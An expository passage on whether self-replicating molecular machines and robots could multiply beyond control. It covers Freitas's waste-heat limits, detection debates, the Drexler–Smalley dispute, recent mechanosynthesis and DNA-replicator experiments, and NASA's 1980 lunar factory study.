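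To find out how fast the machines could work, Freitas used the balance between the heat that the Earth's surface receives and the heat that it radiates away:

P(machines) + P(sun) = 4πR² · ε · σ · T⁴

The left side adds the heat from the machines to the heat from sunlight, which is about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. On the right, 4πR² is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates (Freitas used 0.97, close to the maximum of one), σ is a physical constant, and T is the temperature in kelvin. A warmer planet radiates much more because the heat it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature.

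Without machines, the two sides balance at 281 kelvin, or 8°C. This is colder than the real Earth because Freitas ignored the greenhouse effect. To raise the temperature by 4°C, the machines would have to release about 10¹⁶ watts, which is 6 per cent of the power of sunlight and about a thousand times the power people generated in 2000. Freitas estimated that the last doubling would release 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. Dividing this heat by the power gives the shortest time the last doubling can take, 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is the "20 months" for which the paper is best known.

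The time depends heavily on how much warming the machines cause and how efficiently they build:

| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Once the machines reach a heat limit, their total heat output can't rise, so they can add only a fixed mass each second and every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last doubling therefore takes about half the total time spent under the limit. In Freitas's example with 19°C of warming, the machines reach the limit when they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent as much as all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

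By that rule, the 20 months should be about 40, because the figure covers only the last doubling. But a larger error made the estimate too long. Drexler's 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished product, and Freitas applied it to the whole mass of life, although less than a quarter of that mass could become machines. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas calculates that burning every living thing would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in the 20-month calculation. Sunlight can't supply the difference, because the balance already counts all of it as heat. Releasing 10²³ joules at 10¹⁶ watts would take about four months, so Freitas's own assumptions suggest that the whole conversion would take about four months at 4°C of warming.

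The waste-heat limit is sound and applies to more than molecular machines. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that if a civilisation's energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, its waste heat would make its planet uninhabitable in a few hundred years.

The oceans could in principle absorb all the heat from burning the biosphere and warm by only about 0.01°C, but the machines would be on leaves and bark, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. Freitas estimated that if they ate everything in three hours, pushing the heat through a centimetre of still air would take a temperature difference of about 7,000°C. In the two-hour outbreak, the heat would burn up the machines' food. Heat also makes molecular machines less reliable, and Freitas later suspected that even room temperature might be too warm. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, he reported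 signs that some diamond-building reactions go wrong at 300 kelvin, though they work well at 80.

### Machines that don't hide

Freitas chose the 4°C figure because it was close to the smallest change that climate monitoring would detect at once, not because it was a physical limit. The machines in the 20-month case must therefore restrict their own growth to avoid detection. Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, called this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper, agreed that machines could not stay hidden for that long, but replied that the paper's purpose was to set outer limits.

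The objection matters a great deal for mindless machines. Unless somebody had programmed them to slow down, they would go on copying themselves until heat, a shortage of resources or people stopped them. The bottom row of the table is a better guide to such an outbreak. It gives 12 days for the last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram, and so three or four weeks under the heat limit. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, cite Freitas for a conversion within "a few weeks", which fits only this row.

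With the smaller heat total of 10²³ joules, the same row gives about three days. The heat could not spread evenly around the planet that quickly, so conditions near the plants would matter more than the global balance. Freitas's estimate for still air implies that the machines would need about ten days to avoid boiling the water in their food if the heat escaped evenly from the Earth's whole surface. They would need about a month if it escaped only from land, where nearly all the food is. Wind would shorten both times by mixing the air, but Freitas did not calculate by how much. Machines that started from one place would need about a month to travel round the world in any case. An accidental outbreak would therefore probably take weeks, if the machines could do everything that Freitas assumed.

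Finney also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too pessimistic about the machines' efficiency. By Freitas's figures, plants need only 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months in Freitas's example would shrink to three weeks.

Bradbury answered that early machines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. Machines that wasted little heat would also be slow, because reactions that run close to equilibrium take longer. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) gives this some support. It derives a minimum for the heat that a self-replicator must give off, which is higher for a molecule that copies itself faster or lasts longer. But it also estimates that one self-copying RNA molecule, which doubles in an hour, already works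 close to its minimum. A self-replicator can therefore be highly efficient and still double fairly quickly, at least if it is much simpler than a machine that consumes trees.

Peter McCluskey pointed out on another mailing list that the machines would not have to convert everything they destroyed. They might turn 10 per cent of the living matter around them into copies and cut up the rest. Building the copies produces most of the heat, so this could let the destruction spread ten times faster than Freitas's limit allowed. Locusts can ruin a harvest without turning the whole field into locusts, and machines could similarly kill trees by stripping their leaves. McCluskey proposed calculating the limit from the least energy needed to disable a kilogram of living matter, but nobody in the discussion attempted the calculation.

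### A smaller biosphere

Freitas used an estimate of 1,100 billion tonnes for the carbon in living things. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo combined hundreds of studies in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) and estimated 550 billion tonnes. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* still gives this as the global reference figure. With half as much life, the machines would have half as much to build and half as much heat to get rid of, so Freitas's 20 months become 10, and the four months from the smaller heat total become two.

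The time for pure doubling hardly changes, because halving the food removes only the last doubling and shortens the 7,600 seconds by about 70. For the same reason, an error in the new estimate would also make little difference to that figure. The heat-limited time is more sensitive to the amount of food. Bar-On and colleagues give an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way, so the 10 months could be between 6 and 17.

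In the newer survey, plants account for about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and the sea holds only about 6 billion. About 15 per cent of the total is deep underground, mostly in bacteria, where machines on the surface would not reach it. Stems and trunks make up about 70 per cent of plant matter. Leaves and roots contain about 150 billion tonnes of carbon. Machines that ate only those would consume them in less than three months at Freitas's rate for 4°C of warming, and few plants would survive.

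A very slow outbreak would also have to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year. The range is wide because nobody knew how strongly the remaining plants would respond to the extra carbon dioxide and space. Machines that kept their heat low enough to escape notice for decades might never consume plants faster than they grew back.

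### On the seabed and on bare rock

Freitas also considered machines that would multiply on something other than living matter and attack the biosphere later, or smother it.

The first, "grey plankton", would live on the seabed. Frozen methane and dissolved carbon dioxide in the sea contain more than 40 times as much carbon as Freitas counted in living things. Combining the two gases produces carbon and water but releases only 0.5 megajoules of energy per kilogram of carbon, a tiny fraction of what building copies would require. The machines would probably have to bring oxygen down from the surface, and Freitas imagined them carrying it in microscopic pressurised tanks. Once they had multiplied, they could come ashore.

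Freitas argued that the machines' heat would reveal an outbreak early. By his formula, 0.005 watts per square metre would warm the lowest 100 metres of water by 1°C, which would be noticeable. About 20,000 tonnes of machines worldwide, copying themselves every 1,000 seconds, would produce that much heat. By then they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon.

But the Earth's interior already sends out about 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the alarm level, according to an earlier part of the same paper. Moving water carries this heat away, preventing the 10°C warming of the lowest 100 metres of seawater that the formula would predict. It would carry away the machines' heat too, so a population much larger than 20,000 tonnes might go unnoticed unless people sampled the mud directly. Freitas suggested sampling, but warned that the machines would be hard to pick out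 among the bacteria and other particles.

"Grey lichen" would grow on land from the silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen in rock. Rock offers so little chemical energy that these machines would have to run on sunlight. If they covered all the land on Earth and captured 30 per cent of the visible light for eight hours a day, they could build about 60,000 tonnes of new machines a second. At that rate, they would need about 2.6 years to match Freitas's figure for the mass of all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of every continent.

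The slow pace would give people time to respond, but monitoring heat wouldn't help them detect the machines. The machines would add almost no heat, because the ground would have turned the same sunlight into heat without them. Freitas relied instead on testing soil for particles that looked like neither rock nor microbes, and 2.6 years is long enough for many tests.

### Three and a half hours

Freitas concluded that every scenario in the paper appeared to allow early detection and therefore a rapid defence. The airborne machines, or "grey dust", are the hardest case for this conclusion.

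These machines would float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought such a design would be very difficult but possible in theory. Carbon would limit how fast they could replicate, because carbon dioxide makes up so little of the air. A machine one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) in radius would need nearly three and a half hours to collect enough for one copy. Smaller machines have more surface for their mass, so they would collect enough sooner, but they would also need proportionally more protection from ultraviolet light, which breaks chemical bonds. Allowing for a graphite shield, Freitas settled on a radius of 275 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a replication time of about 46 minutes.

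A population that started from one machine would block 1 per cent of the sunlight worldwide after 1.85 days. Freitas took this as the point at which instruments that measure sunlight would certainly detect the dimming. The machines would block all of it after 2.0 days, roughly three and a half hours later. They would then weigh about 370 million tonnes in total, spread so thinly that the air would be about as dusty as in an ordinary industrial city.

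After that, the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially, which Freitas called the "opacity brake". They would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air, and Freitas argued that defenders could catch up in that time. His argument is reasonable as far as saving the atmosphere's carbon goes, but the response would mostly take place in darkness, since one sweep of the atmosphere by his proposed clean-up machines would take about 24 hours. Finney called the threat "amazingly virulent" and doubted that the clean-up would work, because any machines it missed could start the process again.

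Better instruments would help only modestly. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might find the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final number. At 2,750 seconds per generation, this would extend the warning from three and a half hours to 14. The gain is small because the monitors would detect a million times fewer machines than before, but the machines multiply a million-fold in about ten hours.

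Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for warnings about artificial intelligence, objected that Freitas had made the machines too fragile. The shield calculation assumes that a single broken bond destroys a machine, which is cautious when proving that a machine would work but not when estimating how fast a dangerous one could spread. If a machine could survive a thousand broken bonds, Freitas's formula would allow a thinner shield and a radius of about 200 nanometres. It would then copy itself in a little over half an hour, and the three and a half hours would shrink to about two and a half.

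If the machines all started in one place, most of the world would have more time than the two-day figure suggests, because that figure ignores travel. In 1.85 days, a wind of 10 metres a second would carry them only about 1,600 kilometres. They would still be over less than 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, and they would already be blocking roughly half the sunlight there. People below would have noticed well before that, and the rest of the world would still have weeks. The three and a half hours apply to machines released at many places at once. Freitas also considered machines designed to multiply quietly and then switch to destruction, which could leave even less time.

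### What early detection is worth

The mailing-list argument focused increasingly on detection. Finney imagined billions of seeds scattered over the land, all growing at full speed. He calculated that their heat output would take only six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes, to rise from a level that would eventually warm the Earth by 4°C to one that would eventually bring it to boiling point.

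The calculation gets the heat output roughly right but overstates how quickly the temperature would change. At the higher output, the atmosphere as a whole would warm by about 6°C a day, and burning the entire biosphere would release only enough heat to warm it by about 20°C, so the world would not boil in ten minutes, or at all. At the lower output, the atmosphere would warm by less than 0.2°C a day, so a global rise of 4°C would come too late to warn of fast-growing machines.

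Bradbury replied that growth could not be uniform, because deserts, ice and open ocean have too little material for carbon-based machines to consume. The machines would therefore produce local hot spots, which satellites could detect. Bradbury also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized chemical analysers to pick up gases, such as nitrogen oxides, that the machines would give off as they broke down living matter. With weather data to help interpret the readings, the network might detect an outbreak long before the planet had warmed by 4°C.

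Using satellites to look for hot spots is a good defence against an accidental release, which would probably begin as a single hot spot. Finney pointed out that it would do much less against millions or billions of hot spots, and that even very sensitive instruments would detect machines that doubled every 100 seconds only minutes or an hour sooner. Eugene Leitl added that satellites need a clear line of sight and enough coverage to watch the whole surface. Leitl thought a reliable defence would need sensors and response equipment all over the landscape, and would take far longer to develop than "a fairly stupid brute-force autoreplicator".

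Bradbury distinguished machines that arose by accident from those designed to evade detection, and was willing to accept drastic measures against the second kind, including burning out infected regions and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons. Such measures might stop an outbreak, but a population that people can suppress only by destroying its habitat already meets the test for being out of control.

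Bradbury also conceded that even 20 months' warning might not be enough if nobody had prepared. If weapons and equipment were already in place, people could respond within days or weeks, so seven months would be as good as 20. Several of Freitas's critics thought the paper treated detection as the hard part and defence as the easy part. McCluskey cited AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as threats that people have often detected early but failed to contain.

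## Can free-range molecular machines be built, and could one arise by accident?

Freitas assumed that free-range molecular machines existed and calculated what would follow. In one sense they already exist, since a bacterium is a molecular machine that copies itself using materials it finds around it. It is much less clear whether people could build one that isn't alive, perhaps made of harder materials and able to consume a wider range of them. Even if such a machine is physically possible, it might never arise by accident and might appear only if somebody set out to build it.

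### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had drawn Smalley into nanotechnology in 1991, but he came to think that its assembler could never work. He gave two reasons in a 2001 article in Scientific American. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would need enough arms to hold every atom involved in a reaction, and because the arms are themselves made of atoms, they would not all fit into such a small space. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom bonded to an arm might not come off where the assembler needed to put it.

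Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed that December with three further letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He wrote that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and it would not need to hold each atom because the atoms were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, which carry out reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins there, have no fingers either.

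Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work only in water. He thought a machine that depended on them could make little beyond the materials found in living bodies, so it could never make steel or a silicon crystal. It would also have many of the weaknesses of living things. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

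Drexler chose the dry machine, in which conveyors and positioning arms would bring the reactants together. The reactants would rarely meet anything else they could react with, and would collide repeatedly at the best angle. He expected each arm to carry out about a million steps a second with well-chosen reactants, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Atoms have to move along a particular path as they rearrange, and he thought a few simple arm movements could not guide them along it. He predicted that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would ever work reliably.

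The exchange ended on bad terms. Smalley had just read 30 school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

Neither Smalley nor Drexler had the experiments to settle the matter. Smalley had no proof that dry, guided chemistry was impossible, and Drexler relied on calculations and on analogies with known reactions. But Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. Almost two decades of research had shown them working without it, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, pointed out in a reply on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. The center also conceded that nobody knew the limits of such chemistry.

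Even if Smalley had been right about everything, his argument would rule out only some runaway machines. It would exclude Freitas's diamond machines, but a water-based replicator would still be possible. Bacteria are water-based replicators, and they spread very well even though they cannot make hard materials such as steel.

### What the 2006 review found

In 2003, Congress passed a law requiring the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, parts drift and join by themselves, as water molecules do when they form an ice crystal. The council's committee decided to also consider more ambitious systems, including the kind Drexler had proposed.

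The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly was already good enough for materials and simple devices. It would fail for very complex products, because each extra part adds another chance of a mistake that simple self-assembly cannot correct. Drexler's proposals were harder to judge because, although they relied on accepted science, hardly anyone had tested their key ideas in the laboratory. The committee concluded that the range of reactions such systems could eventually perform, along with their error rates, speed and efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could carry out experiments.

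The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built and which would need cables stronger than any yet made. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, although the first satellite didn't reach orbit until 1957.

The committee was assessing manufacturing. A free-range replicator would have to build parts as precisely as a factory does and also find and digest its own raw materials outdoors, so the committee's uncertainty applies even more strongly to it.

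### Two carbon atoms at a time

About 20 years later, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, began to publish the experiments that the committee wanted. The company's papers have many authors, including Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who together wrote the 2004 survey of replicators.

The company's method adapts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by moving a sharp tip across it and measuring a tiny electric current. Ordinary tips are poorly suited to chemistry because the user seldom knows exactly which atoms are at the end. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) inverted the arrangement by standing specially designed molecules on a surface to act as the tips and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule can both image the chip and react with it. According to Biostasis'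 *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a cryonics website, the team pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip in 27 of 28 attempts.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms. Their molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and two carbon atoms at the top, covered by a protective iodine atom. The operators strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot. They use a voltage to knock the iodine off the molecule, line the molecule up with the spot, and switch the voltage off. Then they push the chip and the molecule together, 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the chip. When they pull the two apart, the carbon usually breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip.

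This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and added pairs to carbon already on the chip to make chains of four atoms. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all eight atoms without a mistake.

The results go against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together would mostly cause the wrong reaction, but they also show why his worry about sticky fingers was reasonable. Whether the carbon stays on the chip depends on which bond breaks as the two sides separate, and its bonds to the molecule and the chip are almost equally strong. The team calculated that the bond to the chip was very slightly weaker, so the carbon would tend to stay on the molecule. In the experiment, the bond to the molecule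 usually broke instead, so the committee had been right to want experiments as well as theory.

Chemists can also change how tightly a tool holds its carbon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on silicon without the protective hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The team then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced one germanium atom with carbon to hold the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

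Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be design problems in these systems, and that Drexler was right on the central point. That seems fair, but Smalley's list of reactions is still short. The tools in these papers can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and attach a pair of carbon atoms to silicon or to another carbon pair.

They are also a very long way from building a machine. Freitas's smallest replicator had about 70 million atoms, which would take 35 million transfers at two atoms each. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, no more than about one transfer in 50 million could fail. A run of 163 successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Repairs would ease this requirement, and Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom. Speed is just as big an obstacle. At one transfer a minute, the job would take more than 60 years,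 while Freitas allowed his machine 100 seconds to do it.

Each molecule can deliver its carbon only once, after which the operators move to a fresh one. The work takes place in an extreme vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, or 77 for some of the silicon removal. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the carbon experiment another step towards advanced nanotechnology, but not yet a molecular assembler. The experiment brings people closer to making precise parts, but it provides nothing that a free-range replicator would need to survive outdoors.

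### DNA robots that copy themselves

Some artificial molecular machines already replicate. In *Toward 3D DNA Industrial Nanorobots*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues describe a robot they built, about 100 nanometres across, from three flat plates of folded DNA joined like the corner of a box. The researchers put it in a liquid with loose plates and lower the temperature. Three plates attach to the robot's edges and fold inwards to complete the box, ultraviolet light welds them together, and heat releases them as a new corner. The new corner is a complement of the original, as a cast is of a mould, so reproducing the original robot takes a second round with a second set of plates.

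In one round, complete corners rose from 13.4 to 19.4 per cent of the DNA structures in the liquid, an increase of 0.45 offspring for each parent. At that rate the population would double in about two rounds if none were lost. Plates without a robot produced no detectable corners, and robots that the team deliberately folded the wrong way produced almost none.

This is mindless, exponential self-replication, but the robot does only the last and easiest part of the work. The researchers make the plates, which are complicated structures, and the robot joins three of them. New Atlas' *DNA-folding nanorobots can manufacture limitless copies of themselves* noted that the robots can't make anything without a supply of exactly the right pieces of DNA. They therefore could not copy themselves in the wild.

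Newer versions also depend on people. Zhang, Sha and Chaikin (2025), in *An enzyme-based approach for highly efficient self-replication of DNA origami dimers*, used enzymes to copy a simpler unit of two plates. *Self-replication of DNA cross-tile patterns from temperature-selected species* (2026) describes a similar system in which an enzyme joins the plates, so that step needs no ultraviolet lamp. But somebody still has to supply the enzyme and the plates, and heat and cool the liquid.

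### Robots smaller than a grain of salt

In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced swimming robots that come closer to operating on their own. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), each is about 0.3 millimetres long and carries solar cells, temperature sensors and a complete computer. It swims by creating an electric field that pushes charged particles in the water, which drag the water with them. It has no moving parts to break and can keep swimming for months under a lamp. It can travel up to one body length a second, or about a metre an hour.

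These robots can't copy themselves or build anything else. People make them in sheets with the methods used for computer chips (University of Michigan, *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks*, 2025) and program them with pulses of light.

Even if a robot like this had tools, it would have very little energy to use them. Its solar cells produce 75 billionths of a watt. Building a solid piece of silicon the robot's size, about 7 millionths of a gram, would take 0.7 joules at Drexler's 100 megajoules per kilogram. The robot would need three and a half months to collect that much energy, even if it spent none on swimming or computing.

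The table compares the three technologies with the conditions that a runaway population has to meet.

| Condition | Carbon-placing microscope | DNA robots | Swimming microrobots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy it can find and use | No, laboratory power | No, the laboratory supplies heat and often light | Yes, light |
| Materials it can find and turn into parts | No, needs ready-made molecules and a prepared chip | No, needs ready-made DNA plates | No, can't make parts |
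| A plan it can copy | No, people and computers direct it | In part, it copies the arrangement of the plates | No, people send its program |
| A way to spread | No | Only by drifting in liquid | Yes, slowly, in liquid |
| Tolerance of outdoor conditions | No, needs a vacuum and extreme cold | No, needs a controlled solution | Unproven, but lasts for months in the laboratory |
| Copying that outpaces removal | Makes no copies | Only while people supply plates and run the cycles | Makes no copies |

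None of them can find raw materials and turn them into parts. Combining them wouldn't help much, because a microrobot is a chip, and neither the microscope nor the DNA robots can make one.

### Why a nanofactory would not run wild

These machines are too limited to start an outbreak today. The argument about accidents concerns a future in which molecular manufacturing works well.

Drexler's own idea of that future had changed. His 1986 book described assemblers copying themselves in a vat, but in the 2003 letters he described desktop nanofactories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix and Drexler set out what this meant for safety in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". According to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message was that systems which don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient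 way to manufacture things.

The argument starts from what a manufacturer wants, which is a lot of goods at low cost.

1. A factory that runs on a pure chemical, such as acetylene, needs only the tools to handle that chemical. To live on leaves or soil, it would also need equipment for recognising, breaking down and sorting a great many substances, which would take up space and energy without increasing output.
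2. One outside computer can direct every arm in the factory. If each molecular machine carried its own complete plan, the factory would have to build the same memory billions of times over.
3. Arms work best when they are fixed to a frame and conveyors bring them their parts. Machines that wandered about would need propulsion, navigation and a portable source of energy.
4. The owner of a nanofactory can order it to build a second one, and the two can then build two more. Production can therefore grow exponentially even though none of the small machines inside can copy itself.
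5. An efficient nanofactory would therefore be unable to feed, direct or move itself outdoors. If it broke down or someone stole it, it would stop when its supplies ran out. A fault might damage some of its parts, but it would not produce a digestive system, an onboard plan and a means of travel that all worked together.
6. A runaway machine would need all of these, so somebody would have to design it on purpose. That would be difficult, and a manufacturer would have little to gain from it.

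Gradual evolution wouldn't easily bypass the fifth step. In the forum example of a machine that copied itself after every metre, the faulty machines took over because each made its own copies without an order from anyone. A nanofactory makes another only when its owner orders one and supplies the chemicals, so a slightly altered factory wouldn't be copied more often for being slightly better at working outdoors.

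Freitas and Merkle reached a similar judgement about a related scheme called exponential assembly, which they call "inherently safe". A tiny robotic arm on one surface builds a second arm on a facing surface. The two arms build two more, and the number keeps doubling, as in Drexler's bottle, until both surfaces are full. But the arms' parts, power and instructions all come from outside. The system uses a *broadcast architecture*, in which machines carry no full building plan and act only on instructions sent to them.

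This argument is convincing about factory accidents. Its weakest step is the claim that manufacturers would gain little from machines that gather their own raw materials. Pure feedstock costs money, and somebody has to deliver it. Farmers grow wheat because it builds itself from air, water and soil. A company might want solar collectors that spread across a desert in the same way, or machines that multiply in an oil spill and eat it. Such products would have several abilities that a nanofactory lacks, and their makers would have added them for commercial reasons.

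### Is self-replication the right thing to worry about?

J. Storrs Hall, another nanotechnology researcher, thinks that whether a machine can copy itself is a bad test of its danger. In Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*, Hall compares two desktop factories. One makes tiny standard blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The other uses purchased cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them.

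The block-assembling factory does perhaps a tenth as much work as the acetylene factory, but it could probably copy itself fairly easily, because a machine that simple might consist entirely of blocks. Hall estimates that the acetylene factory would need about 100 times as much machinery to build all of its own block-making equipment, so it could not copy itself. Yet both factories can make the same products, and the acetylene factory can even make the block-assembling one. The acetylene factory would also be far more useful to a hostile government that could steal either machine to develop its own nanotechnology. Hall concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

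The DNA robots illustrate Hall's point. They can replicate because people have already done the hard part, while a much more capable machine might not be able to replicate. A law that banned everything self-replicating would ban these robots but allow the acetylene factory.

But Hall's conclusion is too broad. Both factories are autoproductive systems at most, since they stop when nobody buys them supplies. The example compares how useful they would be to a thief, which doesn't show that free-range replication is a poor measure of danger. A machine that could copy itself from grass would be dangerous in a way neither factory is, because it could keep spreading after its makers lost track of it. Closure is a better guide to that danger than self-replication alone, as long as it is measured against what a machine can find outdoors.

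### People who would build one on purpose

Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible. Their case against accidents is that sensible manufacturers would have no reason to build such machines, which does not apply to someone who wants to cause harm. They thought other weapons would be easier to make and attract more investment. That may be true for armies, which usually want weapons they can aim and switch off, but it is less reassuring when the attacker doesn't care how far the damage spreads.

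Good nanofactories would also make that person's task easier, because even one that can't get out of control might be able to build the parts of a machine that can. The difficulty of building such a machine protects people today, when the best tools can add two carbon atoms at a time, but it would protect them much less if precise molecular parts became cheap.

Researchers in artificial life have a more innocent reason to build replicators: they want to study them. *Self-replication of DNA cross-tile patterns from temperature-selected species* presents its system as a contribution to research on selection and evolution. The purpose of such experiments is to make a machine that evolves. Researchers may also want their replicators to depend less on supplies, because an artificial organism that can feed itself is more like a living one. If such a machine escaped from a laboratory, the outbreak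 would be accidental, even though researchers had built the machine deliberately.

Current experiments are far from that point. In August 2026, Science Japan reported that researchers had made a long artificial genome that helps to copy itself in a test tube. The DNA encodes a group of proteins that replicate it, and a mixture of ingredients taken from cells makes those proteins. The genome can't make that mixture, so the copying stops when the ingredients run out.

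## Could full-size robots multiply beyond control?

Full-size robots depend on supplies too. To multiply on their own, they would have to make or find motors, gears, wiring and computer chips. Nobody has built a robot that can do this from raw materials, but several existing machines can do part of the job.

### The missing five per cent

Suppose that a 100-kilogram robot can make 95 kilograms of its own parts from scrap, and that people supply the other five kilograms, mostly chips and precision bearings. Its closure by weight is 95 per cent. If a warehouse holds 1,000 kits of the missing parts, the robots will use them up in about ten doublings. The population will then stop at 1,001, however much scrap is left. If a supplier starts to deliver 100 kits a month, the population will grow by 100 a month instead of doubling.

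Higher closure makes supplied parts go further but doesn't remove the limit. At 95 per cent closure, a tonne of supplied parts is enough for 20 tonnes of robot, and at 99 per cent it is enough for 100 tonnes. Robots that could take chips from old phones and cars would keep multiplying for longer without a supplier, but people made those chips too, and the robots would eventually run out.

Measuring by weight can also make a robot look more independent than it is. A chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes some of the most elaborate factories in the world, so a robot that makes 95 per cent of its own parts by weight might be doing far less than 95 per cent of the work needed to copy itself.

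### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study tried to design a factory with closure as near to 100 per cent as possible. According to Freitas and Merkle, an earlier NASA working group had estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while machinery that copied itself first would take less than 20 years. The leaders of the summer study still planned to avoid self-replication, which they considered controversial, until NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on it. Four participants, including Freitas, then left to form their own team.

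NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes the team's design for a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon. Its robots pave a disc 120 metres across and put up a roof of solar cells. Other robots, modelled on front loaders, dig up the soil. Chemical plants separate it into useful materials, furnaces and lasers turn these into parts, and assembly robots build the parts into more machines. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly deliver that much, and partly because some equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical chemical plant, for example, weighed about a tonne.

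The team also chose the replication time of one working year, then checked it against rough estimates of what the machinery could do. In the growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the Moon's two-week nights. Two years is about 63,000 times the 1,000 seconds that Drexler allowed an assembler.

Even so, if each factory builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after 20 calendar years, including the time needed to set up the first. The team also considered factories that cooperate, so that N of them finish the next one in 1/N of a working year. The population then multiplies by about 2.7 every working year instead of doubling, and reaches about 12,400 in the same 20 years. After 36 years, the cooperating factories could produce nearly four billion tonnes of goods a year, roughly as much as all human industry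 did at the time of the study.

All of this assumes complete closure, which the team divided into matter, energy and information. The solar roof would supply the energy. Matter was harder, because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. The list of parts ends only if each kind requires, on average, less than one new kind, and even then it can be long. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part will need 2,000 in total if each requires half a new kind on average, and 10,000 if each requires nine-tenths.

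The factory would also need the right elements. To obtain all 84 elements in the team's model of American industry, it would have to process almost three tonnes of lunar soil for every kilogram of machinery, and copying could take a century or more. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply more than 90 per cent of each kilogram, and nearly all the extra digging would be for the last few per cent.

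NASA therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and send the rest from Earth. The team called these imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. A factory built this way would stop multiplying soon after shipments from Earth stopped. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the agency never funded the project.

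### Machines that copy part of themselves

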